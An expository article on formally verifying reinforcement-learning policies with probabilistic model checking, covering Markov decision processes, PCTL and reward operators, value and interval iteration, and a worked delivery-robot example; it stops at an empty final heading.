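# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning policies against logics of probability and expected reward

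## What it means to verify an agent's policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which is now usually a neural network. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or algorithms whose answers amount to proof, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. To verify a policy, an engineer models the environment, writes the requirement as a formula, and determines whether an agent following the policy in that model meets the requirement.

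Environments are uncertain, so the interesting requirements concern probabilities and averages. For example, a robot should deliver its parcel with probability at least 0.95, or use less than a certain amount of energy on an average trip. Logicians have built formal languages for such requirements, and the best known is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the algorithms that check these requirements to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify randomised programs whose correctness had been hard to establish. They see a recent shift from checking finished systems towards computing policies that meet a specification by construction, and a growing exchange with reinforcement learning, which often uses the same kind of model.

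### Models, policies and paths

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, finite in the basic theory, one of which is the initial state. Every state has at least one available action, and each action available in a state has a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "done" or "hurt" mark the states that matter to a requirement, and rewards or costs are numbers attached to states and actions. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for that state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

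A path is a complete run of the model, usually infinite, in which states and actions alternate. A history is a finite beginning of a path: everything that has happened up to now. (Stit logic, a logic of agency whose name abbreviates "seeing to it that", uses "history" for the complete run.)

A policy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the actions available in its last state. Policies are also called strategies, schedulers or controllers, and *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, calls them adversaries. A policy is memoryless if it assigns the same distribution to all histories that end in the same state, and history-dependent otherwise. It is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action after every history, and randomised otherwise. The two distinctions are independent. A feed-forward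 network that reads the current state is a memoryless policy, whereas a recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its choice can depend on the whole history.

An MDP alone has no probabilities for its paths. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out, nobody can define a probability space on it while the choice of actions is open. Add a policy $\pi$, and every history has a definite probability:

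$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_0a_0s_1\dots s_n)=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_0a_0\dots s_i)\cdot P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i).$$

Each step multiplies a history's probability by the probability that the agent picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. The set of all infinite paths that begin with a given history (its cylinder set) has the same probability as that history. These probabilities determine a unique probability measure over infinite paths, which gives the probability of events such as "the run eventually reaches a done state" and the expected value of any reward collected along the way.

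A policy settles every choice in an MDP, leaving a purely random process called the induced Markov chain. In the general construction that Forejt and colleagues use, the chain's states are the histories of the MDP, which form an infinite tree. Each infinite path of the MDP corresponds to exactly one path of the chain, the sequence of its successively longer histories. For a memoryless policy, the original states carry all the information, so the tree is unnecessary. For a policy with finite memory, the chain must also track the policy's memory mode. In one example from Forejt and colleagues, an agent chooses at random between a risky and a safe procedure on the first attempt and always takes the safe one afterwards. This policy has two memory modes, and its infinite chain reduces to one with nine states.

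### A delivery robot

For example, suppose a delivery robot is at "start" and can act fast or slow. Acting fast takes it to "done" with probability 0.9 and to "hurt", where someone has been harmed, with probability 0.1. Acting slow takes it to "done" with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it at "start", where it can choose again. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching "done" adds 5. Both "done" and "hurt" are final, with no further rewards or penalties.

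If the robot always acts fast, the run lasts one step. The robot reaches "done" with probability 0.9, and the expected reward is $0.9\cdot 5-1=3.5$. If it always acts slow, it reaches "done" at step $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, and these probabilities add up to 1. The robot could stay at "start" forever, but that path has probability 0, because the probability of staying there for $n$ steps is $1/2^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. The average run takes two steps, so the expected reward is $5-2=3$.

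These are the only deterministic memoryless policies. History-dependent and randomised ones lie between them:

| Policy | Class | Probability of "done" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always fast | memoryless, deterministic | 0.90 | 3.50 |
| always slow | memoryless, deterministic | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| slow once, then fast | history-dependent, deterministic | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| fast with probability 1/3 at every choice | memoryless, randomised | 0.95 | 3.25 |

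Under "slow once, then fast", the only history that ends in "hurt" is a slow step back to "start" followed by a fast step to "hurt". Its probability is $0.5\cdot 0.1=0.05$, so the probability of ending in "done" is 0.95.

The figures in the table fall on a line because the probability of harm and the expected reward are both linear in $y$, the probability that the robot ever acts fast. The robot can act fast at most once, so harm has probability $0.1y$. The run ends on a slow step with probability $1-y$, and each slow step ends it half the time, so the expected number of slow steps is $2(1-y)$. The expected reward is therefore $5(1-0.1y)-y-2(1-y)=3+0.5y$. Both the expected reward and the probability of harm increase with $y$, whatever rule the robot uses to choose between fast and slow.

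Suppose now that the operator requires "done with probability at least 0.95". The reward-optimal policy, always fast, fails this requirement. An algorithm that maximised expected reward perfectly would still produce this policy, because the reward penalises harm only through the lost payment. Trained policies show the same gap between reward and safety. *VESPA* (2026), which presents a method for verifying and repairing learned policies, compares the average return of policies with what a verifier can prove about them. The average return neither indicated whether a policy was safe nor ranked policies by their safety.

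The table also shows why the class of policies matters. To meet the requirement, the robot must keep $y$ at or below 0.5, so the best reward it can earn is 3.25. No deterministic memoryless policy earns that much while meeting the requirement; the robot needs either memory or randomisation. Other combinations of goals require both. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives a small MDP with two conditions, each requiring that runs keep returning to a certain kind of state with positive probability. An agent can achieve either condition alone with probability 1, but it needs both memory and randomisation to achieve the two together. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) treats needing both as normal when several payoffs compete, whereas a simple policy suffices for many single objectives.

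A single objective can also require memory if it has a deadline. Suppose the robot has two steps to reach "done". Choosing slow and then fast succeeds with probability 0.95, while the best memoryless policy, even if randomized, succeeds with probability only about 0.903. The robot should switch to fast on its last attempt because it no longer needs to preserve a second chance, but a memoryless policy cannot tell the last attempt from the first.

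### This policy, every policy, some policy

"Does the robot meet the requirement?" has three different meanings, and they have different answers.

Verification can address a particular policy, such as the trained network. The policy induces a Markov chain, and the requirement is either true or false of that chain. Always choosing fast gives a probability of 0.9, which fails the requirement, and always choosing slow gives a probability of 1, which passes.

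Every policy meets the requirement exactly when the lowest probability over all policies is at least 0.95. For the robot it is 0.9, so at least one policy fails. There are infinitely many policies, but they don't all have to be checked. Forejt and colleagues use the fact that some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the lowest probability of reaching a set of states, and another attains the highest. For the robot, checking two policies is enough. Every policy does meet a weaker requirement, "done with probability at least 0.9". This would be a strong result because it would cover any network trained for this task in this model.

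One can also ask whether some policy meets the requirement. Here the answer is yes, because the always-slow policy does. For a simple requirement like this, the algorithm that checks every policy can also answer this question, because some policy reaches "done" with probability at least 0.95 exactly when it is false that all policies reach it with a lower probability.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, describes queries about every policy or some policy as the standard ones. This reflects the field's origins. In a model of a network protocol, the open choices often stand for things outside the designer's control, such as the order in which parallel processes run or the behaviour of an unknown component, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. When the open choices belong to an agent, requiring a guarantee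 for every policy is usually too demanding, while asking about some policy addresses the design question of whether a solution exists and an algorithm can produce it. If every policy meets the requirement, the trained policy does too, and if no policy meets it, the trained policy fails. Neither is true for the robot, so an operator has to check its trained policy directly to learn whether it meets the requirement.

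A requirement with several parts is also ambiguous about whether a single policy must meet them all. For example, "done with probability at least 0.95" and "expected reward at least 3.4" can each be met by some policy, but no policy meets both, because any policy that meets the first has an expected reward of at most 3.25. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, stress the corresponding point for formulas with several probability bounds. Model checkers often evaluate each bound against its own best or worst policy, whereas someone who wants to deploy a policy needs a single one that satisfies the whole formula.

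### Single decisions and whole runs

Much of the published work on verifying trained networks addresses narrower questions than these. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, by the strength of their guarantees and by their temporal scope. Temporal scope matters most here. Step-wise methods examine one decision at a time, while multi-step methods examine how the agent and its environment interact over a run.

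A step-wise check takes the network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if $f(x)\in Y$ for some $x$ in $X$. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, $X$ contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one, and the forbidden output is "forward". Some tools search for an input that violates the property and return it as a counterexample. Others compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for inputs in $X$. If that bound does not overlap $Y$, the property holds for all of $X$. If it overlaps $Y$ only in part, the result is inconclusive, and the tool splits $X$ and checks each piece. The exact problem is NP-hard, so the effort grows exponentially in the worst case. Step-wise verification is nevertheless the most mature part of the field, and only three entries in the survey's comparison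 of methods cover multiple steps.

Related methods look for all the unsafe inputs in $X$, so that an engineer can see where a policy fails and where to retrain it. Exact enumeration is slow. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that it took 6,352 seconds, while an approximation that covered about 91 per cent of the unsafe inputs took 12.8 seconds.

Checking a policy's decisions one at a time does not establish how a whole run will go. The simplest reason is that the transition probabilities are not part of $f$, $X$ or $Y$. A step-wise check of the delivery robot can confirm that the network outputs "slow" whenever a person stands nearby, but it cannot yield the number 0.9, because that number depends on both the environment and the policy.

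Small risks also accumulate. Suppose a rule permits any action with at most a 10 per cent chance of harm. Acting fast complies every time, yet a robot that makes ten fast deliveries avoids harm in all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Errors can also compound less visibly, through the states that the agent brings about. A slightly poor steering decision, acceptable in itself, puts a vehicle in a slightly unusual position, where the next decision is a little worse, and so on until the inputs lie outside every region $X$ that anyone has examined. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at each time step and still violate safety over a long horizon.

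Some requirements are about reaching a goal. Forejt and colleagues add a "wait" action to the initial state of an MDP for a task that can succeed or fail. A policy that always waits there never does anything dangerous, but it completes the task with probability 0.

If the forbidden outputs are chosen well enough, checking individual decisions can guarantee that a whole run is safe. Let $C$ be a set of harmless states, and suppose that from every state in $C$ the policy takes only actions whose every possible outcome is also in $C$. Then, by induction, a run that starts in $C$ never leaves it. Control engineers use this idea in barrier functions, which certify such a set, and in shields, which block actions at run time. For the delivery robot, "never act fast" is a rule of this kind, so checking individual decisions against it is enough to rule out harm entirely. But the induction needs a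 proof that the permitted actions cannot lead out of $C$ in the given environment, and finding $C$ is often the hard part. When engineers train a second network to represent the set, they have to verify that network as well. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. The argument also works only for harm that the agent can avoid with certainty. If every available action carries some risk, no such set exists, and someone has to compute or bound the probability of harm over the run.

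Whole-run methods have a wider scope, but outer bounds on the reachable states grow looser with every step, and combining a model with an automaton that tracks a temporal requirement can enlarge the model exponentially. The survey found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so claims about which of these methods scales best rest on separate experiments that are hard to compare.

### Four kinds of evidence

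The survey's contrast between formal and probabilistic methods can mislead a reader who comes from model checking. "Done with probability 0.9" is a statement about a probability, but for the delivery robot it follows by arithmetic and is as certain as a theorem. Whether a requirement mentions probability is separate from whether the method of checking it could be wrong by chance. Claims about policies can be sorted by whether they rest on theorems, exact computation, proved bounds or statistics.

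A theorem covers every model that satisfies its hypotheses. For example, in any finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy attains the highest probability of reaching a target. A theorem applies to a particular network only if its hypotheses hold for that network, and someone has to check that separately.

Exact computation takes one finite model and one policy, or all policies of that model, and returns the probability or the expected reward, up to the precision of the arithmetic. The result is certain for the model but does not account for features of the world that the model omits. Large models can make the computation infeasible, though size alone is a poor guide to whether they will. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose Markov chains had more than ten billion states,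 which was feasible because the models were so regular.

When the states are continuous or the policy is a large network, often the best available result is a proved bound, which guarantees that the true value lies on one side of a number. If the robot must reach "done" with probability at least 0.95, a proof that the probability is at most 0.93 refutes the requirement and a proof that it is at least 0.97 establishes it, but a proof that it is at least 0.85 leaves the question open. Bounds can also be loose for reasons that have little to do with the policy. In one set of experiments in *VESPA*, the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, which left only a lower bound on the number of steps for which the policy was safe. Lower bounds of this kind cannot show which of two policies is safe for longer.

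Statistical evidence comes from sampled runs. A policy that fails with probability above 0.05 produces 59 successful runs in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so 59 independent successes support the requirement of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence. Twenty would be too few, because the always-fast robot, which fails the requirement, completes twenty deliveries without harm about 12 per cent of the time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that sampling works particularly well when the model is a Markov chain with no open choices and the property has a finite time horizon. A trained policy meets the first condition because it settles every choice. The method needs only a simulator or the real environment to draw runs from, not a table of transition probabilities, but there is always a stated chance that the sample was lucky.

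## How formulas about probability and expected reward are computed

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false of a state, and a path formula is true or false of a path. Forejt and colleagues give the following grammar, in which $\phi$ stands for a state formula and $\psi$ for a path formula:

$$\phi ::= \text{true}\mid c\mid \phi\wedge\phi\mid\neg\phi\mid \mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi]\qquad\qquad \psi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\phi\mid \phi\,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\phi\mid\phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\phi$$

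Here $c$ is a label such as "done", $p$ is a probability, $k$ is a number of steps, and $\bowtie$ is one of $<,\le,\ge,>$.

"Next", $\mathrm{X}\,\phi$, holds on a path if $\phi$ is true after one step. "Until", $\phi_1\,\mathrm{U}\,\phi_2$, holds if some state on the path satisfies $\phi_2$ and every state before it satisfies $\phi_1$. "Bounded until", $\phi_1\,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\phi_2$, also requires the path to reach the $\phi_2$ state within $k$ steps. "Eventually $\phi$", $\mathrm{F}\,\phi$, abbreviates $\text{true}\,\mathrm{U}\,\phi$, and "always $\phi$", $\mathrm{G}\,\phi$, means that $\phi$ holds in every state on the path. Since the grammar has no negation for path formulas, $\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\mathrm{G}\,\phi]$ is shorthand for $\mathrm{P}_{\le 1-p}[\mathrm{F}\,\neg\phi]$. For the delivery robot, "done with probability at least 0.95" becomes $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$.

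A state satisfies $\mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$ if, under every policy, the total probability of the paths from that state that satisfy $\psi$ is within the bound. When the policy is open, a state may therefore satisfy neither a bound nor its complement. The robot satisfies neither $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ nor $\mathrm{P}_{<0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$, because always-fast reaches $\text{done}$ with probability 0.9 and always-slow with probability 1. The formula $\neg\mathrm{P}_{<0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ means that some policy achieves at least 0.95, which is true for the robot.

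Probability bounds can be nested. One of Forejt and colleagues' examples is $\neg\text{oper}\rightarrow\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{F}\,(\mathrm{P}_{>0.99}[\mathrm{G}^{\le100}\,\text{oper}])]$, which means that a system that is down will, with probability 1, reach a state from which it has a greater than 0.99 chance of staying up for 100 time units. Each $\mathrm{P}$ is evaluated over all policies separately, rather than under one policy fixed for the whole formula.

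PCTL restricts how requirements can be written in two ways. First, every temporal operator needs its own $\mathrm{P}$ directly in front of it. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) describes an office robot with the formula $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{F}(\text{coffee}\wedge\mathrm{F}\,\text{office})]$, meaning that with probability at least 0.9 it fetches coffee and then reaches the office. The inner $\mathrm{F}$ has no $\mathrm{P}$, so this formula belongs to a probabilistic version of linear temporal logic (LTL), whose algorithms first combine the model with an automaton. Second, labels describe states, not actions. PRISM is a widely used model checker, and its developers therefore advise anyone who wants the probability of an action to add a small component to the model that changes state when the action occurs.

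### Operators for expected reward

A reward structure attaches a non-negative number $r(s)$ to each state and $r(s,a)$ to each action in a state. Three operators bound the expected value of different quantities:

- $\mathrm{R}_{\bowtie q}[\mathrm{I}^{=k}]$ bounds the reward of the state that the agent is in at step $k$, such as the length of a queue after 200 steps.
- $\mathrm{R}_{\bowtie q}[\mathrm{C}^{\le k}]$ bounds the reward accumulated over the first $k$ steps, such as the energy used in the first 1,000.
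- $\mathrm{R}_{\bowtie q}[\mathrm{F}\,\phi]$ bounds the reward accumulated until the agent first reaches a state that satisfies $\phi$, such as the cost of completing a task.

In the third case the sum stops just before the target state, so a reward attached to the target does not count. The robot's reward of 5 would therefore be left out if an engineer attached it to "done". The robot also receives −1 for every step, and the definition does not allow negative rewards. The engineer can solve both problems by giving each action its average reward, which is $0.9\cdot5-1=3.5$ for acting fast and $0.5\cdot5-1=1.5$ for acting slow. Both values are non-negative, and because expectation is linear, the expected total of every policy is unchanged.

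### One policy: linear equations

Suppose a memoryless policy is fixed, so the model is a finite Markov chain with transition probabilities $P(s,s')$. Let $T$ be the set of target states and $x_s$ the probability of reaching $T$ from $s$. A path from $s$ outside $T$ must first move somewhere, and what happens afterwards depends only on where it lands. Adding up over the possible first moves gives

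$$x_s=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s\in T\\ 0&\text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } T\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under always-fast, "done" has value 1 and "hurt" has value 0, so $x_{\text{start}}=0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot0=0.9$. Under always-slow, $x_{\text{start}}=0.5\cdot1+0.5\,x_{\text{start}}$, and hence $x_{\text{start}}=1$.

The middle line of the definition is essential because "hurt" leads only to itself. Without that line, its equation would be $x_{\text{hurt}}=x_{\text{hurt}}$, which every number satisfies, and setting it to 1 would give always-fast a success probability of 1. An algorithm therefore first searches the graph of possible moves for states that cannot reach the target and fixes their values at 0. The remaining equations have exactly one solution. In matrix form they are $x=Ax+b$, where $A$ holds the transition probabilities among undecided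 states and $b$ holds the probabilities of entering $T$ in one step. The solution is $b+Ab+A^2b+\cdots$, whose terms are the probabilities of arriving at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. For always-slow, the sum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$.

The same argument works for expected reward. If the chain reaches $T$ with probability 1 from every state, the expected reward $y_s$ until $T$ is 0 for $s\in T$ and otherwise satisfies

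$$y_s=r_s+\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,y_{s'},$$

where $r_s$ is the reward earned in $s$ for its state and the action that the policy takes there. Take "done or hurt" as the target. Always-fast gives $y_{\text{start}}=3.5$, and always-slow gives $y_{\text{start}}=1.5+0.5\,y_{\text{start}}$, so $y_{\text{start}}=3$. These are the values that came from adding up the runs directly.

For a general until formula $\phi_1\,\mathrm{U}\,\phi_2$, the algorithm makes every state that satisfies neither $\phi_1$ nor $\phi_2$ final, so that paths that enter it cannot reach the target, and then solves the same equations. Roy and colleagues apply this method to trained agents by building the Markov chain that each learned policy induces and using PRISM to compute, for every state, the probability that a formula holds.

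### All policies: minimum and maximum

When the policy is open, each state has one candidate value per action, and the optimal policy takes the smallest or the largest. For the minimum probability of reaching $T$ the equations become

$$x_s=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$$

for every state that is neither in $T$ nor known to have value 0. The equations for the maximum replace "min" with "max". On the robot they are

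$$x^{\min}=\min(0.9,\;0.5+0.5\,x^{\min}),\qquad x^{\max}=\max(0.9,\;0.5+0.5\,x^{\max}).$$

The solutions are $x^{\min}=0.9$ and $x^{\max}=1$. A model checker decides $\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\psi]$ by comparing $p$ with the minimum and $\mathrm{P}_{\le p}[\psi]$ by comparing $p$ with the maximum.

As with a single policy, a graph search finds the states with value 0. For the minimum, the search starts from $T$ and repeatedly adds any state whose every action has some chance of moving into the set. From a state that is never added, the agent can avoid $T$ forever, so its minimum is 0. The search uses only which moves are possible, not their probabilities. Once those states are fixed at 0, the equations for the minimum have a unique solution. The equations for the maximum may have several, and the true values are the least solution. For example, if the robot could only act fast or wait at "start",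 its equation would be $x=\max(0.9,x)$. Every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies this equation, but the robot's chance of success is at most 0.9.

Value iteration solves the equations by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others, inserts these values on the right-hand side, and uses the results for the next sweep. After $n$ sweeps, the values are exactly the minimum or maximum probabilities of reaching $T$ within $n$ steps. For the robot's maximum, the values at "start" are 0, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and the distance from 1 halves at each sweep after the first. For the minimum, they are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9, and then stay at 0.9. For bounded until, the algorithm can stop after $k$ sweeps with the exact answer.

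Linear programming finds the unbounded values directly. For the maximum, the program minimises $\sum_s x_s$ subject to $x_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$ for every undecided state and every action. Any numbers that meet these constraints are upper bounds on the true probabilities, and the smallest such numbers are the true probabilities. For the robot, the program minimises $x$ subject to $x\ge0.9$ and $x\ge0.5+0.5x$. The second constraint requires $x\ge1$, so the answer is 1. For the minimum, the program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities. The robot's constraints are then $x\le0.9$ and $x\le0.5+0.5x$, and the answer is 0.9.

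A third method, policy iteration, solves the linear equations for one policy, switches every state to a better action if there is one, and repeats. Under an initial policy of always-fast, "start" has value 0.9. Taking one slow step first would raise this to $0.5+0.5\cdot0.9=0.95$, so the algorithm switches to slow. The new value is 1, which no switch improves, so the algorithm stops.

The three methods differ mainly in how they scale. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes linear programming as the best method in theory, because it gives exact fractions in polynomial time, but notes that it often performs worse than the others on models with more than a few thousand states. Value iteration is usually the default. Forejt and colleagues timed it on standard benchmarks, where model size was a poor predictor of running time. A model of a network-access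 protocol with about 1.46 million states needed 118 sweeps and 3.5 seconds, while a consensus protocol with about 166,000 states needed 70,681 sweeps and more than six minutes. The Gauss–Seidel variant, which uses each new value as soon as it is available, halved the work on the consensus model.

Expected rewards follow the same pattern, with the action's reward added inside the minimum or maximum. The results for the robot are:

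| Query from "start" | Always fast | Always slow | Minimum, all policies | Maximum, all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "done" within 2 steps | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "done" eventually | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reward over the first 2 steps | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| Reward until "done or hurt" | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Reward until "done" | ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | ∞ |

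### Why deterministic memoryless policies are enough

In the rows without a step limit, one of the two deterministic memoryless policies attains each extreme. The general theorem about reaching a target also holds for the expected reward until a target. Its proof uses two observations and a final check.

An agent can pick one optimal action for each state and always use it. Randomising cannot help, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which lies between the smallest and the largest. Remembering the past cannot help either, because the future from a state depends only on that state and on later choices, so the best continuation after one history is equally good after any other history that ends in the same state.

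When maximising, choosing an action that appears optimal in each state does not guarantee that the resulting policy attains the optimal value. Suppose the robot can wait as well as act fast or slow. The maximum at "start" is 1, and waiting appears optimal because it leads back to a state with value 1. But a robot that always waits never delivers anything. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording a new action for a state during value iteration only when it strictly raises the state's value, so that every recorded action makes progress towards the target. The optimal values then satisfy the linear equations for the Markov chain that the policy induces. These equations have only one solution, so the policy's success probability is the optimum.

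When a formula has a step limit, a memoryless policy may no longer be enough. In the robot example with a two-step deadline, the policy that achieves the 0.95 in the table's first row is "slow once, then fast", which requires memory. Forejt and colleagues show that optimizing the reward at step $k$ can require memory even in a model without randomness, because the agent may have to wait for the right moment to move. Adding a step counter to the state solves this problem. In the larger model, step-bounded rewards become rewards until a target, and a deterministic memoryless policy is again enough. LTL formulas can similarly require memory to track how much of a task is complete.

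### Rewards that never reach their target

The last row of the table gives always-fast an infinite expected reward, although the robot never earns more than 4 in a single run. This is because a path that never reaches the target counts by convention as having infinite reward, which *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition. Always-fast misses "done" with probability 0.1, and an average that includes infinity with positive probability is infinite.

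PRISM's developers call this a design choice. If the reward measures time, a run that never reaches its goal accumulates it forever, so infinity is the natural answer. For MDPs, they say that the maximum expected reward is finite exactly when the minimum probability of reaching the target is 1, and the minimum expected reward is finite exactly when the maximum probability is 1. The robot's probability of reaching "done" ranges from 0.9 to 1, so the table has a finite minimum and an infinite maximum.

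The convention is cautious for costs, since "expected energy until done is at most 10" fails for any policy that might never finish. It has the opposite effect for earnings. Always-fast has a real average of 3.5, yet it satisfies "expected reward until done is at least 4", only because the robot sometimes harms someone. Always-slow, which harms nobody, fails the same formula.

The robot stops earning reward once it reaches "hurt", so the right target is "done or hurt", which every policy reaches with probability 1. Published models use the same kind of target. Volk and colleagues compute the expected number of rounds in their board game until either the players or their opponent, a raven, wins, and obtain between 20.88 and 22.34 depending on how the players choose. If the target had been a win for the players alone, even the minimum would have been infinite, because the best possible play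 wins with probability only about 0.63.

Zero rewards cause a separate difficulty for minimum expected reward. If the robot can wait with zero reward, its equation is $y=\min(3.5,\;1.5+0.5y,\;y)$, which every number up to 3 satisfies, and value iteration from 0 stays at 0. The correct minimum is 3, because waiting forever never reaches the target and so has infinite reward by the convention. Model checkers have to remove such zero-reward loops before solving the equations.

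### Discounted and undiscounted reward

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum, $\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The standard reward operators do not discount rewards. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, for example, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) define the agents' learning objective with a discount factor but require an undiscounted expected reward of at least 7 by the end of the task.

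Discounting changes the values of policies and can change which policy is best. With $\gamma=0.9$, always-fast keeps its value of 3.5, because it acts only once. Always-slow satisfies $y=1.5+0.9\cdot0.5\,y$, so its value falls from 3 to about 2.73. Suppose that harming someone reduces the robot's reward by 7. Always-fast is then worth $3.5-0.1\cdot7=2.8$, which is less than always-slow's undiscounted value but more than its discounted value. A learning algorithm that solved the discounted problem perfectly would therefore return the policy that the undiscounted reward ranks lower, because the discount makes a delivery one step later worth 10 per cent less.

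A model checker can still compute a discounted value if the engineer changes the model so that each step ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise continues as before. A reward at step $k$ then counts only if the run has lasted that long, which has probability $\gamma^k$, so the undiscounted expected reward in the new model equals the expected discounted reward in the old one. The agent was trained on this discounted value, but the operator's requirement may concern the undiscounted total instead.

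### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true values but may never reach them, so it needs a stopping rule. The common rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold in one sweep. Forejt and colleagues show that the remaining error can be larger than the threshold, using a task whose safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise has to be repeated. The best success probability is $0.3/0.4=0.75$. With a threshold of 0.001, the algorithm stops after 23 sweeps, with one value still off by 0.00151.

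That error is slight, but it can be much larger in slower models. Suppose the robot's slow action succeeds with probability only 0.0001 and otherwise leaves the robot at "start". The maximum probability of "done" is still 1, since the robot can try forever. Value iteration gives 0.9 after one sweep and $0.0001+0.9999\cdot0.9=0.90001$ after two. With a threshold of 0.001 it stops there, and the operator would wrongly conclude that no policy achieves 0.95. Even with a threshold of $10^{-6}$, it stops about 0.01 short of the true value, a gap ten thousand times the threshold, because each sweep closes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining gap.

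Because the values rise from 0, stopping early always gives an underestimate (apart from rounding). When the formula requires a minimum probability of success, an underestimate can only cause a good policy to be rejected. But an operator who checks $\mathrm{P}_{\le0.05}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{hurt}]$ this way could approve an unsafe robot, because the computed probability of harm can be below 0.05 when the true probability is above it.

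Discounting avoids the problem because each sweep then multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. If the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, later sweeps can change each value by at most $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a stopping threshold of $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which guarantees a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. This threshold approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the guarantee does not hold for undiscounted problems.

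*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that until a few years earlier, nobody knew a practical stopping rule with a guarantee, even for reachability, and every implementation stopped on a best-effort basis. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that premature stopping had occurred in practical benchmarks as well as invented examples.

Interval iteration fixes this by computing an upper bound as well, using the same equations for both bounds. The lower bound starts at 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, and the upper bound starts at 0 for states that cannot reach the target and 1 elsewhere. The true value always lies between them, so the algorithm can stop when the gap is smaller than the error the user accepts. In the slow-robot example, the bounds after two sweeps are 0.90001 and 1, so the algorithm continues. For the original robot's minimum, both bounds equal 0.9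 after four sweeps.

However, the upper sequence can get stuck. If the robot can only act fast or wait, its upper bound is $\max(0.9,1)=1$ after every sweep while the lower bound stays at 0.9, so the gap never closes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) traces such failures to end components, which are sets of states that an agent can choose to stay in forever. A graph search can find these components, and the algorithm then merges each into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. If no actions lead out, the algorithm makes the merged state final. Removing the waiting loop lowers the robot's upper bound to 0.9 at the next sweep.

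*Sound Value Iteration* instead derives its bounds from the probability $l$ of reaching the target within $k$ steps and the probability $u$ that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. In a Markov chain, let $M$ be the highest success probability among the undecided states. For the state that attains it, $M\le l+uM$, so $M\le l/(1-u)$. The lowest success probability has a matching lower bound. For always-slow, one step gives $l=u=0.5$, so both bounds are $0.5/0.5=1$ and the answer is already exact. The paper extends the idea to MDPs and expected rewards.

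These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A program can keep the true value between its bounds by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) formally proves that a floating-point implementation of the algorithm is correct. Sound methods are not always the default, and the user still has to choose the precision. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1, the computed best winning probability in their game fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

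### The cost of checking a formula

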